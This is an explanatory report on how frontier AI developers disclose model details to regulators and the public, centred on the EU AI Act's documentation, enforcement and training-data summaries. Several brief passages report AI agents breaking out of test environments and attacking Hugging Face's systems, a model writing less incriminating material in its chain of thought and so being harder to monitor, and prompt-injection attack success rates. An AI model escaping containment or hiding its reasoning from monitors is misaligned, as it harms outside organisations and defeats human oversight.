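# Confidential disclosure to regulators versus public disclosure of frontier AI model details

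## What developers disclose, to whom, and why they withhold

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models of their time. A small number of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for most of the field's short history these developers decided for themselves what to disclose publicly. Legislators have begun to require some disclosures. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products) to keep a technical file and give it on request to the AI Office, the supervisor within the European Commission. They must also publish a summary of their training data. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers to publish some documents on their websites and to send other reports confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services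 (Cal OES).

Public disclosure means publishing information so that anyone can read, use and criticise it. Confidential disclosure means giving information to an authority that must keep it from the public. An authority that receives the full details can use its legal powers to act on them, but it is one institution with limited staff, and it must keep most of what it learns confidential. Thousands of people may read a published description, including rivals and criminals, but none of them can compel the developer to do anything. Much of the argument over AI transparency is about whether confidential review by an authority can replace public scrutiny.

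### Model details

Model details are the facts about how a developer made and tested a model. The architecture is the design of the neural network, and it shows which family the model belongs to and which weaknesses it probably shares with that family. The parameter count is the number of adjustable values that training sets. It measures the model's size and gives a rough idea of what the model costs to run. Training data are the text, images, sound and video from which the model learned. They show whose work the developer used and which subjects the training covered. The training method is the series of procedures that turned those data into a working model, and it shows what behaviour the developer rewarded. Compute, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), measures the scale of the training run. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations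 poses systemic risk, and it puts extra duties on the developer. Evaluation results are scores on tests of skill or safety, and they show what the model did under the test conditions.

When a developer withholds one of these facts, readers may have less reason to trust another that it has published. A test score, for instance, means less if the model saw the questions during training. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that OpenAI accidentally included portions of BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks, in GPT-4's training set, and so left BIG-bench out of the reported results. OpenAI also found that GPT-4 had seen a minority of its exam questions in training, so it ran each exam again without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. These checks were careful, but no reader of the report could repeat them because OpenAI did not release the training data.

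### How publication narrowed

In 2020 OpenAI still routinely published most such facts. Its paper on GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, gave the parameter count (175 billion), the layout of the network, the mix of datasets and the compute. The GPT-4 report of March 2023 disclosed less about how OpenAI built the model. It gives detailed results, such as a score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile of human test takers, but describes the model's development in only a few sentences. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) on a mixture of public and licensed data, then adjusted it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers steer further training. The report states that it contains "no further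 details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", dataset construction or training method.

One result in the report shows what this costs a scientific reader. OpenAI wanted to know before the end of training how good GPT-4 would be, as measured by its loss, the size of its errors in predicting the next token. It trained much smaller models by the same method, with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their losses:

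L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the compute, L is the loss, and a, b and c are constants determined by the fit, with c being the error that remains however much compute is added. Extended to GPT-4's own compute, the curve predicted the final loss with high accuracy. OpenAI says it made the prediction shortly after the training run started and used no partial results, but only the company's word supports that date. Readers cannot repeat the work because the plot shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, the test text came from OpenAI's internal code, and the report omits the training method.

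Outsiders immediately began estimating the undisclosed numbers. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), for example, estimated the parameter count that same month.

By 2026 developers usually disclosed details of a model in a system card, a document published at the model's release that deals mainly with safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, is a long example that includes some unflattering results. OpenAI reports that Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on its own scale of dangerous capabilities, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it is less likely to write incriminating material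 in its chain of thought, the working text that a model produces before it answers. Other results favour Astra. The testing company Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks that hid malicious instructions in outside content, and estimated that 8.5% would succeed against Astra within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also includes a change log. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, after finding that it had configured the earlier evaluation wrongly.

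The section on data and training has only two general paragraphs. OpenAI says that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets", which it filtered partly to reduce personal information, and that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The section does not give the architecture, parameter count or compute. It is vaguer about the sources of the data than the GPT-4 report, which distinguished public from licensed material. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for the flagship that followed in November, has a similar balance, with one heading for data and training and more than a dozen for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards.

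OpenAI is not the only developer that does this. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026, *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Version 5.2 came in November, and the blogger thezvi found in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the training section of its card did not differ meaningfully from those of earlier cards. The trend extends beyond these two companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average developer's yearly transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Developers have mainly cut what they say about how a model was made, and they still write at length about how it behaves.

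Developers commonly withhold model details for three reasons. The plainest is competition, since a rival that learns how a model was made can avoid the cost of working it out. The second is security, which OpenAI hinted at in its 2023 GPT-4 report by citing "safety implications". Details that help a scientist may also help someone who wants to rebuild a dangerous model or defeat its safeguards. The third is litigation, which the GPT-4 report does not mention. Copyright holders can use a list of training sources as evidence, and the sums at stake are large, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic suggests.

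### Four audiences

Developers can disclose facts about a model to the public, downstream providers, authorities or outside evaluators. The public includes researchers, journalists, rivals, customers and the people whose work went into the training data. Downstream providers are companies that build another developer's model into their own AI systems, and they need to know what the model can do and where it fails. Authorities are public bodies with legal powers over developers or a legal right to receive their reports, such as the AI Office and Cal OES. Outside evaluators are people or organisations that test a model or examine its records but are not employed by the developer. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government, but it counts as an evaluator here because it is not a regulator.

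Disclosure to any of these audiences also varies in its level of detail. OpenAI has publicly described Astra's training data twice. The system card refers to "diverse datasets", while the summary required by the AI Act gives size ranges. For audio, the options are less than 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million hours, and more than 1 million hours. OpenAI selected the highest range for both audio and video. This is more detail than the card gives, but the top range has no upper limit, so two million hours and two hundred million would look the same. The summary describes the sources only in general terms, as publicly available conversational, narrated or instructional material. Anthropic's public description of Claude Sonnet 5.5 is similarly general, saying that the training mix may include feedback, bug reports and data that users have explicitly permitted the company to use. A single document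 can also exist at two levels of detail when parts of it are redacted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses the scope of its own redactions.

A finding that reaches the developer before release can still change the product. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received updated versions of the model on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its own account about two weeks later, on 2 December. Anthropic also let the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation METR and a third evaluator, Frontier Design, test the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude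 Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Recipients differ in what they may say publicly. SecureBio published under its own name. Evaluators' results can also reach the public through the developer's document. OpenAI's table of contents for the Astra card lists sections on tests by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. In such cases, a reader may want to know who chose the wording. An authority that receives a trade secret (information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect) generally has to keep it confidential, whatever it thinks of the contents.

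| Audience | Usual level of detail | Usual timing | May the recipient publish what it finds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Many evaluation results; training data in broad terms; little or nothing on architecture, size or compute | At release, with later corrections | Yes |
| Downstream providers | Capabilities, limits and what they need to build the model into a product | When they start to build, and after updates | As far as their contract allows |
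| Authorities | Potentially all model details, depending on the law and on what they ask for | On request, at fixed intervals or after an incident | Mostly no |
| Outside evaluators | Access to the model for testing; sometimes internal records | Often some weeks before release | By agreement with the developer |

The rows describe common practice, and individual laws and contracts depart from it.

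### The scientific ideal, and a question that one can test

Scientists have their own reason to dislike the authority's row in that table. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic statement of it in a 1942 essay, later reprinted as *The Normative Structure of Science*. Merton described the rules scientists hold one another to, and two of them bear on secrecy. The first is that results are owned communally, because every discovery builds on the work of others. The discoverer earns recognition for a discovery but has a duty to communicate it and no right to withhold it. The second is organised scepticism, which means that scientists, as a community, suspend judgement on a claim until they have examined it against evidence and logic. No claim is exempt because of who made it.

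Merton described an ideal, and he saw that it conflicts with an economy in which technology is private property. A company breaks no promise by keeping a method secret. But developers also make scientific claims about what their models can do and how safe they are, and they ask others to rely on those claims. One way organised scepticism tests such claims is through reproduction, in which an independent researcher repeats the result using the described method and data. Independent researchers cannot reproduce the GPT-4 scaling curve in this way, however sound it may be.

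*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, bases its advice on the motto "trust but verify". It recommends requiring the industry to publish information and providing ways to verify safety claims independently. That leaves room for disagreement about who should verify the claims and how much of the evidence must be public during that process.

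Confidential disclosure to a regulator seems sufficient for some purposes. If the law attaches duties to a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, an official who can see the true figure can apply the rule without making the figure public. If OpenAI had deposited its GPT-4 prediction with a regulator on the day it was made, the regulator could later have confirmed the date. But a confidential file would not have let other laboratories try the method on their own models and find out where it fails. A downstream provider choosing between two models, or an author who suspects that a developer copied her books, gains little from a file that only officials may open, unless the officials use it to help them.

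Whether confidential disclosure to an authority is enough depends on the purpose of the disclosure. For each purpose, evidence can help to settle who has to act, which model details they need, and whether an authority that holds those details in confidence can do the job itself or get it done without passing them on.

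## Technical documentation held for the EU AI Office

In the European Union, the AI Office has the broadest right to model details. Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act requires a developer to keep up-to-date technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and the results of the model's evaluation. The developer holds this documentation until it is requested by the AI Office or by a national authority that supervises AI systems in a member state.

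This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The current legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the values set in training), its architecture and information on its use. Systemic-risk models, which have extra duties under the Act, are not exempt.

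Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents. All developers must describe the model's intended tasks, architecture, parameter count, inputs and outputs, and licence. They must explain the design of the training process and the reasons for their main choices, and say where the data came from, how much there was and how they selected and checked it. They must also state the compute and energy used. For systemic-risk models, the annex adds evaluation methods and results, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and, where relevant, how the software components fit together. Annex XII gives a shorter list of what downstream providers receive.

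### The Model Documentation Form

The annexes list the subjects to document but mostly leave the level of detail open. Much of that detail comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts and published in July 2025. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Developers that do not sign the Code have the same legal duties but must satisfy the Commission that they meet them by other adequate means.

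The Code includes the *Model Documentation Form*, a template for the file. Crosses beside each field show whether the entry is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Some facts appear at two levels of precision, depending on the recipient.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | About 20 words | Same | Same |
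| Parameter count | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days | A range, such as 3–6 months | Nothing |
| Training energy | At least two significant figures | Same | Nothing |
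| Training stages, and reasons for the main choices | About 600 words | Same | Nothing |
| Types of data source, and how the developer processed the data | Tick boxes and about 300 words | Same | Same |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | About 300 words | Same | Nothing |
| Checks for unsuitable sources and for bias | About 600 words | Same | Nothing |
| Tools, hardware and software needed to use the model | Nothing | Nothing | About 300 words |

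The highest range for the parameter count is "more than 1 trillion". The AI Office can see the exact figure, but a national authority examining a recruitment system built on a frontier model may be unable to tell from that range whether the model has 1.1 trillion parameters or 10 trillion.

The more precise entries also let officials check one number against another. Training compute is roughly

C ≈ D × 86,400 × P × u

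where D is the number of chip-days, 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day, P is the chip's peak speed in operations per second, and u is the fraction of that speed that the training run achieved. Suppose a developer reports 400,000 days on Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform about 312 trillion operations per second in a number format common in training. Even at full speed those chips could have supplied only about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and at a more realistic 40% they would have supplied about 4.3 × 10^24. If the same developer claimed 3 × 10^25, or left out a large part of its chip time, the AI Office would have a reason to ask questions. But both numbers come from the developer, so a consistent pair of false figures would pass.

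The file would be less useful to a scientist than its confidentiality might suggest. The recommended lengths of the written entries for the AI Office total about 2,700 words, including 400 for the whole training process. That is more than OpenAI published about the making of GPT-4, but nobody could rebuild a frontier model from it. The form also has no field for evaluation results, although Article 53 requires them in the documentation. Developers of models with systemic risk report those results separately. The AI Office can request additional information and would probably need to do so to answer most technical questions.

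The developer makes downstream providers' part of the file available to them without waiting for a request. Under the Code, it also answers their requests for further necessary information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. It provides the authorities' part only when the AI Office asks for it, either on its own initiative or on behalf of a national authority. A national authority might need it to check a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, whose maker did not build the underlying model. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and may ask only for the items strictly necessary for the task.

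The Code's transparency rules, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, require developers to keep earlier versions of the file for ten years after the model goes on the market and to protect the file against "unintended alterations". These rules help officials see what a developer recorded in an earlier year. However, the saved versions are weaker evidence of when something was written than a deposit with the authority would be, because the developer holds both the current file and its history. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing some or all of the file but does not require it.

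### Reports on systemic risk

Developers of systemic-risk models must send some documents without a request. Article 55 of the Act requires them to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, maintain adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents. The Code's safety and security chapter implements these duties through three kinds of document.

A safety framework describes how the developer will assess and limit the most serious risks, which include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over the model. The developer gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting or updating the framework.

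A model report applies the framework to a particular model. It describes the model, its development, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and includes available reports from outside evaluators. It must also explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report. The AI Office has no power of prior approval under these rules, and because the report may arrive only when the model is released, it may have little time to find a mistake before the public starts using the model.

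The developer files a serious-incident report when its model contributes to severe harm. The time limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The limit runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so incidents in which it never notices the model's role go unreported. After the first report, the developer updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

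The Code also requires developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a model report must describe, in general terms, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. Developers may remove material that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information, so an outside reader cannot tell how much stronger or weaker the developer's case looks in the unredacted version. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards already contain much of the information required in these summaries.

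### From a request to a fine

Four articles of the Act give the Commission, which includes the AI Office, its powers over model developers. These articles have been enforceable since 2 August 2026.

Article 91 allows the Commission to request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The request must specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

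If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate a risk at EU level, for example after an alert from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. More detailed rules came into force on 10 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, their subjects include the technical means of access, the selection of experts, a developer's right to see the case file and the protection of confidential information.

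Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also ask the developer to reduce that risk.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, fails to comply with a request for information, answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a corrective measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond.

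People other than the developer can also give the AI Office information. Downstream providers have a legal right to complain that a developer has broken the rules, and the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These reports matter because an official who has only the developer's file may have nothing to compare it with. A company that has built a product on the model, or an employee who helped train it, may know that an entry in the file is wrong.

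### What the AI Office may not reveal

Article 53(7) applies the confidentiality rules of Article 78 to any information obtained under Article 53, including trade secrets. These rules require the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. They must also secure the data they receive and delete it once it has served the purpose for which they obtained it. They may still exchange information with other authorities and issue warnings. An official who found a dangerous flaw in a model could therefore warn people about it, but could not publish the developer's file to support the warning.

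In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, an essay on the University of Oxford's law blogs, Gauci argues that Article 78 favours companies. Authorities may request only data that are "strictly necessary", a term the Act does not define, while a company can claim trade secrecy with little evidence. In his account, the authority may then have to litigate before it can see the material, and the company can redact or delay in the meantime. Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a confidentiality claim, after which the authority would automatically see the material in a secure setting.

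For general-purpose AI models, the text of the Act does not support the strongest part of this criticism. Article 78 regulates what authorities do with information and gives developers no right to withhold it. Article 53(7) includes trade secrets in the information that authorities obtain, which would make little sense if developers could hold them back. Article 53(1) also makes the duty to inform downstream providers subject to the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets, but does not qualify the duty to give documentation to the AI Office in this way. A developer that refused a formal request on trade secret grounds would risk a fine under Article 101.

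Gauci himself cites *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that supports the same conclusion. The case involved a credit-scoring company that refused to explain its method to a person it had assessed. In his summary, a supervisory authority or court, not the company, must decide whether trade secrecy protects the information. The case concerned data protection law, but it would be surprising if a company had more freedom to judge its own secrecy claim when its industry's supervisor asked for the information.

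His complaint about procedure is stronger. A developer can still argue that an item is not strictly necessary, and the Act sets no quick way to resolve such a dispute over a request for information. Delay benefits a developer whose model may be obsolete within a year. The detailed rules of August 2026 only partly address this problem because they concern evaluations and fines.

Companies can also invoke secrecy more easily against the public than against the AI Office. Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents, lets EU citizens and residents apply for documents that the Commission holds. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. It must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If it is unclear whether a document can be released,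 the Commission consults the company that wrote it. It may release a redacted version, and an applicant who is refused can ask it to reconsider and then go to court. EU judges have ruled on such disputes over files held by EU agencies.

The public access law covers only documents that an institution holds. If the AI Office has never requested a developer's technical documentation, the Commission has none to release. The rule that officials may request only what is strictly necessary protects developers from excessive demands, but it also keeps material out of reach of public access requests.

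### Access before the powers took effect

In May 2026, before any of these powers were enforceable, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill to examine their newest models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. The Commission had also met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had alarmed governments, but they had not yet discussed access. A Commission spokesperson avoided a question about whether it had asked for access to Mythos. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested the model.

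The situation had improved somewhat by June. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory from August.

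### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests about three weeks after its powers took effect, almost certainly on Monday 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in dealings with the AI Office, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which cannot be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, already describes requests sent that week.

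The Commission sent its safety questions to some of the developers of the most advanced models. They covered cybersecurity and physical security, including protection against theft of a model by people or by AI. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators received, what developers did with the evaluators' recommendations and how they monitored models after release. It sent a separate set of questions, about copyright and public summaries of training data, to more than 30 companies.

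The heading "Simple request for information" left some doubt about whether the recipients had to reply. In EU competition law, a company need not answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Mondaq describes a similar rule under the AI Act for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as those a developer builds on its own model. For the models themselves, Article 91, as adopted in 2024, provides for only one kind of request and requires the developer to supply the information. Euractiv also describes a legal duty to answer, but says a company would face a fine for silence only after a second request.

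Article 101 contains no such condition. Most plausibly, the August requests were binding from the start, and the Commission planned to send a second request before fining anyone for not replying. A false or misleading answer could lead to a fine without a second request.

All the companies replied. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that the AI Office was analysing the answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The public therefore knows what the questions were about and that the companies answered them, but cannot judge whether the answers were good.

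### What the Commission learned about the summer's incidents

By then the AI Office was pursuing a more urgent inquiry into AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision). During the summer, agents had broken out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and entered other organisations' systems. One group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the inquiry the Act's first enforcement test. Citing Euronews, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

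Lawyers disputed whether the Act applied, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official read that exclusion more narrowly, saying the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. A court might disagree, since the exclusion depends on whether the model is on the market and makes no exception for models that escape testing. The argument would matter less for an incident involving a model already on the market. But if the Act does not cover unreleased models, the AI Office's power to demand information is weakest before release, when a developer knows least about what its model will do.

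On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, which affected the EU, which models were involved and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Virkkunen's explanation for these questions is some of the best evidence so far on how well confidential reporting works. In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports. But she said the Commission still lacked a full picture, partly because companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that it had learned of some cases from the press.

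Her remarks do not show that either company concealed an incident, and secrecy rules did not cause the gap. A regulator that relies on developers' reports will miss whatever the developers miss. Journalists helped because they had other sources, but they could not have compelled OpenAI to say how many incidents there had been or which models had caused them.

As far as press coverage shows, the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a corrective measure or a fine by early December 2026.

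### The AI Office's staff

Virkkunen told the Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Many of the others have little to do with supervising models, since the AI Office also promotes research and the use of AI in industry and health. A more useful figure for enforcement is the combined staff of the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, which Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put at 71 in August. The Commission expected to add about 40 posts to the two units during 2027.

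That would bring the total to around 110. The policy organisation Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose AI models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Both numbers are hard to judge without knowing how many evaluations the AI Office intends to run. Reading the answers to a few dozen requests is manageable for 71 people, but repeating a developer's dangerous-capability tests on several frontier models a year would be much more demanding and would need specialists whom the developers could also hire.

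The AI Office has been slow to recruit senior staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that it had attracted some strong researchers but had not yet appointed a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. The Office has since appointed the adviser, who supports model testing and evaluation.

In November 2026, Pour Demain and two other organisations published an open letter to EU leaders, supported by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. The AI Office already has the legal power to test a model. The Act also allows the Commission to set common methods for measuring compute, so that developers' figures are comparable and verifiable. Where it has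 not, the Model Documentation Form lets each developer describe its own method.

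## Public summaries of training data in the EU and California

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used to train a general-purpose AI model. Outsiders can read this summary, but not the technical file that a developer keeps for the AI Office. Most open-source models are exempt from the technical file requirement, but their developers must still publish the summary.

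Recital 107, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, indicates roughly how much detail is enough. The summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", which in practice means that a developer must mention every kind of source it used but need not describe any in depth. It might list its main datasets and describe its other sources in prose. The summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights, while taking due account of trade secrets.

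The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) set a mandatory form for these summaries. It was published in July 2025 after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. According to the notice, the summaries are meant for copyright holders and also for people who want to know whether a company trained on their personal data, companies that want to know how diverse the training data were for a model they build on, and researchers who want to study a model's limits.

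A developer must publish the completed form on its website, and wherever else it distributes the model, by the day the model goes on the EU market. If it keeps training the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data make a material difference. The deadline for older models is August 2027, as it is for the technical file. The AI Office can fine developers that publish no summary or fill in the form badly.

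### What the template asks for

The first part of the template identifies the model and describes its training data as a whole. The developer states whether the data include text, images, audio or video, which languages they cover, and when it collected the most recent material. It also selects one of three size ranges for each kind of data. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

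The top range already does little to distinguish frontier models from small ones. Maynard compared the summaries of 11 models shortly before enforcement began in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were in the top range for text, but so was SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion parameters.

The second part covers the sources of the data, and the level of detail depends on the kind of source.

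| Source | What the developer must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets that anyone can download free | Name and link for each "large" dataset; a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders or their representatives | Whether it has such licences, and for which kinds of data | Who granted the licences and for what works |
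| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
| Websites that the developer scraped (copied automatically) | Names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers; collection period; types of site; a list of the top domains | Most domains, and all individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with its models or data from its other services, and which services | The amount |
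| Synthetic data, produced by another AI model | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market; information about any others | The amount |
| Anything else, such as scanned books or human feedback | A description in prose | Titles and amounts |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of the same kind that the developer used. A developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, for example, would have to name any public text dataset with more than 300 billion tokens, but could leave one with 200 billion unnamed.

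The Commission justifies the light treatment of licensed data by saying that the rights holders are parties to the licences, so they already know about them. That reasoning holds for a newspaper that signed a contract with OpenAI, but the template also counts licences from collecting societies and content aggregators. An author whose publisher passed her books to an aggregator may not know which developers obtained licences for them.

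In the third part, the developer describes how it respected copyright opt-outs. EU law lets developers mine text and data from works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out, so the developer must say which opt-out signals its crawlers obeyed. It must also describe in general terms how it removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material.

The template does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of their sources or list individual works. As Maynard points out, a developer that trained almost entirely on licensed data ticks the same box as one that used a single licensed dataset. The campaign group Open Future had proposed that developers give precise figures for the size and composition of their datasets, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticised the Commission for settling for broad ranges.

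The AI Office checks whether a developer has completed the form correctly, but the Commission says it will not check whether a developer used any particular work. A rights holder who wants to know has to ask the developer or go to court.

### What a site owner, a privacy authority and a researcher can learn

The list of domains is the most specific item in the template. A large developer must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

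For example, a large developer that scraped 10 million domains would list the top 1 million. A small company that scraped the same number would list only 1,000, because its list is capped at that number and 5% would be 500,000. If it had scraped just 10,000 domains, it would list 500.

Even the short list could account for much of the data, because a few very large sites hold a great deal of the web's content. Suppose that the second-largest domain supplied half as much content as the largest, the third supplied a third as much, and so on down the list. The share supplied by the top k of N domains would then be approximately

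S ≈ (ln k + 0.577) / (ln N + 0.577)

If N, the number of scraped domains, is 10 million, the top 1 million would supply about 86% of the content and the top 1,000 about 45%. Real scraping will not follow this pattern exactly, but the general result should hold. The public can see from the list where most of the content came from, but the list leaves out nine in ten site owners.

MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported initial uncertainty about the scope of the 10% requirement after the template came out.

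Suppose a website about regional cookery ranks three-millionth on the large developer's list, so its domain is not published. Its owner can still learn the names of the developer's crawlers and when they were active, and look for them in her server's logs. A match would show that the crawler visited her site, though not that the developer kept the pages for training. If the developer names an archive such as Common Crawl, a free, periodically updated collection of web pages, she can check whether it contains her site, provided she knows which version the developer used. She can also ask the developer directly. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer such questions in good faith.

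This kind of proof can decide a case. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice considered the publisher Like Company's claim against Google in Hungary. The Hungarian court had asked, among other things, whether Google could lawfully train its Gemini models on press articles. Szpunar concluded that these training questions were hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. The judges do not have to follow him, but if they do, a publisher that cannot show its work was in the training data may not get an answer to the legal question. A published list that includes the publisher's domain would help it provide that evidence.

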